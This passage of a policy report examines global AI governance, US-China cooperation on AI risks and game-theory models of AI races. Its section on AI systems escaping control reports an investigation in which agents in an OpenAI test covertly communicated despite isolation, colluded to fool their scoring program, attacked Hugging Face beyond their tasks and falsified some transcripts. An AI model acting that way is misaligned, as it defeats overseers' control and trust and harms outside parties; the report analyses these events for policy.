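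AI rules could conflict in a similar way. One body might require a developer to publish how it tests for dangerous abilities while another forbids it to share those details abroad. The UN advisory body also found no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency" among the groups that write technical standards. It counted 117 AI standards from three leading groups by mid-2024, up from three in 2018.

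Running more forums also costs more. Each needs a secretariat, reports from its members, and machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive. A small country or a charity may be able to attend only one forum.

The UN advisory body examined membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 states belonged to none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. All 29 states in the Western European group belonged to at least one.

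The count makes exclusion look somewhat worse than it is. It leaves out the UN's own work on AI, such as a 2021 recommendation on ethics and two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, and it does not treat a country as a participant just because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. According to a draft slide published by UNCTAD, only nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. Most countries that might soon train a dangerous model were therefore taking part somewhere, although the declarations they had joined imposed few duties. The countries left out are mainly those that will use AI systems and suffer from their failures without helping to decide the rules. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, found that India and the African Union had helped to shape that year's Paris summit, but that over 100 countries still had no meaningful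 voice.

### Maas, Chesterman and the question of power

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the 2020 article on centralisation with Cihon and Kemp, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas treats AI governance as a regime complex that people can improve without first agreeing on a single design, and sees room in it for institutions to experiment and learn from each other.

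Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of the book, objects that institutions cannot be designed without considering who holds power. "We" appears more than 400 times in the book, often in statements about what we should do about AI. But governments, international organisations and companies have different powers, and those with the most power may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. A few companies in a few countries control computing power, cloud services and the development of frontier models. They also decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it.

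One of Chesterman's examples is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but they only "call on" companies to respect human rights. Military AI has a similar problem. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, and the states more able to deploy such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes an earlier article in which Chesterman made the general point that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

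Chesterman thinks governments still have some power. American export controls, for example, have restricted other countries' access to advanced chips. But this power depends on who is in office. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them.

The criticism is sound, but it does not support creating a central institution. A world agency would have only as much power over companies as their host governments chose to give it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp made a similar point in 2020 when they noted that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may owe their strength to American support. Chesterman's account of company power also needs some qualification, because companies make many of the decisions as a result of governments not yet having chosen to make them. Natorski finds that governments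 still control the content of international agreements, and the EU's AI Office can fine developers that sell in Europe.

### Three central institutions

Maas and a colleague found 47 proposals for international AI institutions in a 2023 review that Natorski cites. Many borrow from older institutions. Three designs show the range of what such an institution could control: the inspection of developers, a shared research programme, or the development of advanced AI itself.

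The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspectorate. Under its central bargain, states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept checks that they are not making weapons. A similar agency for AI could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states were meeting their obligations, while companies continued to develop the technology.

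The main objection is that inspectors would have much less to count with AI than with nuclear technology. The UN advisory body notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials, many of them under state control, and that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. Even nuclear inspectors have missed secret programmes, as they did in Iraq before 1991. An AI agency might be able to track advanced chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them, but this would not help it recover model weights that someone had already copied.

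The advisory body decided in 2024 not to recommend such an agency. Its consultations had not established the case for one with enforcement powers, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It suggested that governments reconsider if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, argues that major changes to world institutions usually need a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed one world war and the UN another. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Chesterman writes that by mid-2026, concern about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's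 Claude Mythos Preview had begun to make governments more willing to act.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the model for a shared research centre. Its members pool money, scientists and equipment that few of them could afford alone. An AI version would control its own computers and research programme, and could give members the results of safety research that companies neglect. This would help with problems where progress depends on everyone's combined effort. But the laboratory would have no authority over anyone outside it. It could not stop companies from building dangerous models, and its discoveries might help them build faster. The UN advisory body adds that AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics does.

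A single international project would go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. If the ban held, only MAGIC could release a dangerous model, which would remove the weakest-link problem.

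MAGIC would also put enormous power in the hands of whoever ran it. Forethought worried that a merged Western project would have too few competitors to restrain it, and MAGIC would have none. If its safety methods were flawed, there would be no equally capable laboratory to catch the mistake. The ban would also be hard to enforce. Ball asks how anyone could police international limits on AI without a global surveillance system, and points out that such control conflicts with the sovereignty of every country that wants to use the technology. The project therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks competing developers are more dangerous than a single developer with no rivals.

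### Where a common minimum seems necessary

A common minimum rule is less drastic than any of these institutions. Every participant must meet it but may be stricter. The case for such a rule is strongest where a single failure puts everyone at risk and nobody can reverse it.

Publishing the weights of a model that exceeds an agreed threshold of danger fits this description best. Each country could run its own licensing system, but all would apply at least the same test before a release and block the release if the model failed. Protecting such weights from theft needs a minimum standard for the same reason, as does any limit on building AI that people could not control or contain. Chesterman considers the absence of such "red lines" the main gap in global governance, whereas existing laws on human rights and product liability can deal with many other harms. The UN advisory body says that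 red lines will need worldwide acceptance and monitoring before anyone can enforce them.

Incident warnings need common definitions, though a missing participant would do less damage here. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and a foreign government might not consider the same event serious. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes internationally recognised risk categories, modelled on the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear accidents, and standard procedures for sharing evidence and investigating misuse across borders.

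Much of the rest of oversight can stay divided. Countries can try different rules for hiring software, for labelling AI-generated pictures or for deciding who pays when a product fails, and a bad rule will mostly harm residents of the country that adopts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that coordination restricts sovereignty, reduces experimentation and can take a long time to negotiate. These drawbacks are a good reason to keep a common minimum short.

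Keeping it short might also make it easier to enforce. Anomaly writes that the Montreal Protocol overcame free riding because, once enough countries had signed, members restricted trade with those that stayed out or broke the rules. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty and required cuts only from the wealthiest countries. But Anomaly argues that Montreal also had an easier task, because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals it controlled, while replacing fossil fuels was expensive.

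A ban on all frontier development would require a large sacrifice, as giving up fossil fuels would. A rule that let companies sell access to a dangerous model from their own secure servers, but not publish its weights, would require a smaller one, except from developers whose business depends on openness. At the start, the rule would need to cover every state whose companies could train such a model, but not all 193 UN members. It would fail at once if it left out either the United States or China.

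## Why would AI risks require the major powers to cooperate?

A common rule on dangerous open-weight models would need both the United States and China, but each has a reason to accept it only if the other's restraint makes it safer. People who favour cooperation argue that this is true of several AI risks. Their case has five steps:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. Neither country can prevent those harms alone.
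3. The two countries control most of the capability that could cause them.
4. Competition without coordination makes the harms likelier.
5. Each country therefore gains from cooperating, even if it cares only about itself.

The case for cooperation depends on how much danger remains after a country has taken every sensible precaution at home, since no government can rule out a serious danger entirely. The United States can update its hospitals' software without China's help, for example, but it cannot send its own inspectors to check how a Beijing laboratory isolates its models. The case also depends on the drawbacks of cooperation, such as revealing secrets to a rival. A country that gains from an agreement might gain even more by breaking it while the other side complies, a problem that scholars study with models of AI races.

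### How Americans and Chinese make the case

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) write that it makes no difference whether a person who uses AI to engineer a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid lives in Dalian, Dallas or Delhi. They argue that neither America nor China benefits from a race in which a model from either country could cause a catastrophe.

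Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the United States ahead in AI and still wants it to lead. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) treats the intensity of the competition as a reason for diplomacy. He lists four dangers: attacks by terrorists and other non-state actors, military systems that start or escalate a conflict by accident, a market crash caused by AI trading, and a powerful AI system that pursues aims its creators did not intend.

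Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing published similar lists in May 2026, just before President Trump visited the city. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, reports that Chinese and American experts who meet unofficially share many worries, whatever their politics. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as technological competitors. Sun says that no framework for governing the technology could work without both countries, but denies wanting a "G2" in which they run the world together.

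On November 16, 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that such risks spread quickly and that no country's own controls and emergency services can cope with them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely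 to mean a burst of intelligence.

These writers agree more about the dangers than about who is making them worse. Xiao criticises the United States for treating AI mainly as a contest. Qing Yuan says "individual countries" have made it harder for major powers to work together on military AI or joint risk assessments by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. Sullivan, who worked for an administration that tightened those export controls, cites China's controls on rare earths as a sign of how sharp the competition has become. Each side's case for cooperation therefore includes a request that the other change its policy.

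### How far behind are China's models?

The United States could deal with the newest AI dangers without Chinese developers only for as long as it stays ahead of them, and in 2026 most estimates put its lead at less than a year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it lagged the frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

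Other analysts compare performance at a single moment. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

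These percentages can't be converted into months. When the best models get nearly everything right on a test, a weaker model can score within a few points of them and still be far behind on harder work. The gap also depends on which ability is tested. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI's development and governance, notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth of 189 models in one general evaluation. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

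The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. Ahmed attributes this partly to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CFR adds that American companies are using AI to speed up their own development.

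Even a nine-month American lead is short. Suppose an American company builds a model with a dangerous ability in January and lets customers use it only through its own servers. A Chinese developer eight months behind would have a model with the same ability in September. Zhou points out that three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, all publish the weights of their best models, so anyone might be able to download the Chinese model soon afterwards. Restricting access to the American model would have left enough time to fix a good deal of software, but probably not enough to prepare for a new disease. If the gap widened to several years, the United States would need less help from China with the newest dangers, but it would still need help with any that older models could cause.

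### Attacks by criminals and terrorists

Criminals already use AI against targets in other countries. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers ran security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed models. Britain could not have stopped them by regulating British AI companies.

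It could, however, have stopped many of the attacks by defending itself better. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Earlier that month its head, Richard Horne, had likewise blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated "for far too long", as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). A company that repairs these vulnerabilities is safer from attackers everywhere, whichever country's model they use. Unilateral defence would therefore stop many attacks of this kind.

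Defensive measures may do less against stronger models. On December 1 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC still recommended defensive steps, namely connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Large banks can probably do that, but many small hospitals and water companies cannot. Those hospitals and companies would benefit if developers in both countries warned defenders early about what a new model could do, or waited before publishing its weights.

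Defences against biological weapons are slow and incomplete. A country can control dangerous materials, watch for outbreaks and store protective equipment, but a disease released abroad can still arrive by plane, and vaccines take months to make and distribute. This makes it more valuable to keep attackers from getting expert-level help from AI, which requires developers in each major power to be careful.

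American and Chinese developers don't control the biological laboratories, though. Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher who also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article, writes that better physical security at laboratories would have to be global, and that the United States and China "will not be able to make AI safe on their own". On this view, agreement between the two countries is a foundation for measures that other countries must also take.

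Competition adds to the danger of misuse. According to Zhou, Chinese companies challenge American ones with low prices and open weights, and the American company Meta published weights for a strong model of its own in August 2026. Low prices and open weights help attackers as well as honest users. After the two countries' presidents met in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that their governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol would probably have to address open weights to succeed.

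### AI systems that escape control

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Staff from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

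Many of the agents had tasks that an unnoticed fault in the test had made impossible to complete as intended. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications by the agents.

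The investigators had unusually good access, including more than a thousand full transcripts, and took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models. But they spent only six days on site, their records left out a small part of the activity, and they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Their main findings are still strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of hundreds of agents at once and that an outside company can be harmed as a result. The findings are much weaker evidence that AI systems could survive on their own, because the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR does not describe agents continuing to run outside the computers they had been given or had broken into.

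OpenAI could have prevented the attack without China's help by closing the gap in the shared software through which the agents communicated and removing the impossible tasks. An American regulator could require both changes. But neither OpenAI nor an American regulator can impose these changes on a Chinese developer, and Chinese developers are also attempting ambitious projects. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

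An invented example shows how far one country's precautions go. Suppose that developers in each country have a 4 percent chance per year of losing control of a system that can do worldwide damage, and that the two chances are independent:

| Who takes strong precautions | American risk | Chinese risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |
| The United States only | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |
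| Both countries | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

The United States can remove more than a third of the danger by acting alone, which is worth doing whatever China decides. But most of the remaining danger would then come from China, and China would face the same problem with the United States if only China acted.

The example requires both countries to act, but not necessarily together. Each could test and secure its own models for its own reasons. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it presents as modest and pragmatic but vital. Cooperation would then matter mainly where one side knows something the other doesn't, such as a better way to isolate agents, or where a government hesitates to take precautions because it fears that its rival won't do the same.

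It is harder to show that competition with China makes loss of control more likely. A company in a hurry may well test less carefully, but METR's investigation does not trace the Hugging Face attack to pressure from Chinese rivals. American companies also compete with one another, so they would still have reasons to hurry if China had no AI industry.

### Conflict through error or misreading

Armed forces use AI to make decisions faster, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Qing Yuan warns that a misjudgement by an algorithm could quickly escalate a conflict. Xiao describes the danger that one government mistakes another's technical failure for an attack. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, it may become harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act.

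Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese government network instead. Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from an American company's computers. The true explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, would have sounded absurd. METR had OpenAI's help and access to the agents' reasoning, and it published its findings more than six weeks after the attack began. A foreign government would have had neither, and might have felt it had to respond within hours.

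A government can do only part of what this problem requires on its own. It can keep people in charge of its weapons, test its systems thoroughly and give its commanders more time to decide. But it cannot make a rival believe its explanation after an accident, and the rival's officials need some way to ask for one. Misreading always involves two sides, so the case for direct cooperation is stronger here than for any of the other risks. Competition makes the problem worse, because neither side wants to be slower in a crisis.

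AI errors are more dangerous when nuclear weapons are involved. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and proposes that experts from both countries go through nuclear systems step by step to identify where AI would be too dangerous. Russia, France and Britain don't lead in AI, but they have nuclear weapons and could make the same errors with less advanced systems. Sun wants all three to commit to human control over nuclear weapons.

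None of these writers cites a case in which an AI error brought two countries close to war, so nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. The case for precautions depends more on how bad a war would be and how little a hotline for urgent explanations would cost.

### Accidents in shared infrastructure

Banks, power companies and governments in many countries use the same software and cloud services, so one failure can affect all of them. In an article reproduced in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar of the International Monetary Fund warn that extreme losses from cyber incidents could leave financial institutions short of funding and disrupt wider markets. The trading crash on Sullivan's list could happen without an attacker.

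Qing Yuan gives a recent example from AI. Several flaws in widely used open-source models became known in 2026, and a single flaw harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments had different rules about which flaws to report and when to disclose them, so companies lost time they could have used to limit the damage. The essay does not name the models or companies, so the example is hard to check, but the mechanism is plausible.

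Each country can do much about this by itself. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and regulators can make banks keep backups and avoid depending on a single supplier. But no country can learn quickly on its own about a flaw discovered abroad. That takes technical cooperation, which can be fairly modest. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, argues that the two countries could report incidents to each other and test models together without adopting the same laws, much as American and Soviet experts worked together on nuclear safety.

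The United States and China have no special control over this risk, though. A bank regulator in Switzerland or a software maintainer in Brazil may know about a failure first. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on the faults of comparing AI with nuclear technology, Su and Jia (2025) warn that thinking of AI as a second Cold War may oversimplify the world and overlook everyone except the two main rivals. That criticism applies more to shared infrastructure than to frontier models, which fewer countries can build.

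### Do governments mean what they say?

Official warnings are easy to issue, and governments have reasons to issue them other than concern about AI risks. Chinese officials may hope that talk of shared danger will weaken support for export controls. American officials may use safety talks to slow a competitor. Either government may simply want to look responsible.

President Trump's public remarks about working with China on AI have been mixed. On September 26, 2026, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he likened warnings about AI to "hoaxes" and said of China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Less than two months later, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". The remarks may not contradict each other, since a government could set up guardrails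 without sharing its technology, but neither is a reliable guide to what his government will do.

The *Qiushi* essay has similar limits. As jacquesthibs notes, it does not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing Yuan does call for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times. But the essay first recommends joint projects on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, which have little to do with AI systems escaping control. Editors at the journal's website repeated the warning about human survival eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). The warning was therefore probably deliberate, but that doesn't show that any ministry will act on it.

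Chinese AI companies have shown less public concern about AI risks than American ones. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) identifies a series of essays since 2024 in which leaders of American AI companies describe what could go wrong, and finds no equivalent from China. But these leaders kept building more powerful models while they wrote, so their priorities are unclear from the essays.

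What governments tell their own people should reveal more than what they say at summits. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 government and company documents from the United States and China, leaving out international declarations. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need to tell users how AI systems work. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. The two countries may also give different weight to the risks they both list.

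Research spending and output are harder to fake than expressions of concern. A column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. That suggests real interest among scientists, but it is weaker evidence of interest among the officials who decide whether a company may release a model.

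In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan reports that this seemingly obvious statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China did not want to be seen to differ from its partner. China was eventually willing to differ from Russia, which makes the agreement more significant than a statement nobody would have objected to.

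The best evidence of a government's priorities would come from choices that require it to give something up. Suppose a Chinese developer found that its newest model could help people make biological weapons. If officials made the company keep the weights private, even though it would lose customers, that would be better evidence of their priorities than published essays. The American government would face a comparable test if a leading company's model failed a safety check shortly before a Chinese rival was due to release its own. Some forms of cooperation require much less sincerity. A government that cares only about its own survival still has a reason to warn a nuclear-armed rival that an AI system has malfunctioned.

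## Can rivals in an AI race have reason to hold back?

A government loses very little by warning a rival about a malfunctioning AI system, but it needs a stronger reason to slow its own AI development, because it could lose the lead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that reply is right.

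### Why racing can look better whatever the rival does

Suppose the United States and China each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Restraint means developing advanced AI slowly enough to test and secure it, and racing means skipping some of those precautions to go faster. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American payoff first.

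| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. The United States does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 4 if both had held back.

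Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both sides to race, meaning that this is the only pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Trust doesn't help, because even if the Americans were certain that China would keep a promise to hold back, they would gain by breaking their own.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security in the AI race as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. Safety work that slows development then falls to the lowest level that anyone can get away with. But the formula leaves out the risk of an AI disaster, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while losing control of AI is a future one. A government that disagreed would have different incentives from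 those in the model.

### How a disaster changes the choice

Suppose a country racing alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that lowers its payoff by 10. Its average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so its average payoff falls from 5 to 3. The other numbers stay the same.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, but if China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. The game has two equilibria, one in which both countries restrain and one in which both race, and both countries prefer the first. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

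Whether the United States does better by restraining depends on p, the probability American officials assign to China restraining. Restraint gives the United States an average payoff of 4p, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Restraint is better when 4p > p + 2, so p must be above 2/3. A government that was 60 percent sure its rival would restrain would race, even though it would much rather have an agreement.

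The danger also has to be large enough to change the game. If the loss from a disaster is 10, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. Below that, the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a general version of this condition. The first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable.

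For example, if finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2 and the slower country has a 25 percent chance of winning, a country gains 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 by accelerating alone. The two countries can keep to a slower pace only if they think rushing would do each of them more than 2 units of harm. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on all these values, which may be the least realistic part of the model.

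### Playing the same game repeatedly

Governments make choices about AI every year, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices. This can make restraint stable even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Whether this threat deters racing depends on how much the countries value future payoffs, which game theorists represent with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth 90 percent as much as the same payoff now.

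A country that always restrains gets 4 in every period, which is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. If its rival notices cheating after one period, a cheater gets 5 once and 2 in every later period, a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when:

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. Most governments probably give the future more weight than that.

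Now suppose the rival takes four periods to notice. The cheater gets 5 four times before its payoff falls to 2, and the condition becomes:

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ⁴)/(1 − δ) + 2δ⁴/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ⁴ ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least the fourth root of 1/3, or about 0.76. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive because the punishment starts later and the cheater keeps its extra gains for longer. (Methods of detection come later in the report.)

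The discount factor must also account for the chance that the game ends. If both countries knew which period would be the last, each would race in it, since no punishment could follow. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement would fail from the start. If the end comes at random, the agreement can hold as long as the end is unlikely to come soon. Suppose a very patient government thinks there is a 25 percent chance each period that someone will develop AGI and end the game. Its discount factor is at most 0.75, which is enough if it can detect cheating after one period but slightly too low if detection takes four.

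Abraham and colleagues add a prize for whoever develops AGI. In their version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, and when finishing first isn't worth much more than finishing second. Long timelines therefore help cooperation, because a government that expects AGI within a year or two has little time left to punish cheating or be punished for it.

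### "Racing to the Precipice"

Racing is a matter of degree, because a developer can take more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made the level of precaution the central choice in one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and each chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

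A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/n, the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that safety level, or complete safety if the number is above 1.

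If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take bigger risks because they cannot win otherwise. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. With a larger lead, the best team can take more precautions before the second team finds it worthwhile to take the risks needed to overtake it.

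Setting μ at 2, so that capabilities vary by up to twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all precautions, their equations give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

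More teams, more enmity and more information generally make the race more dangerous in this model. The paper describes the effect of information as surprising. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength, adding teams can reduce the danger slightly, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know everything than to know only its own strength.

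The finding about information seems to count against openness between rivals, but it depends on an extreme assumption. In this model the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If k is a country's capability minus its safety level, then country 1 beats country 2 with probability:

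e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of half a point gives a country a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95 percent chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few precautions is more likely to bring victory. Information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two rivals who compare capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Learning only one's own strength never makes the race safer.

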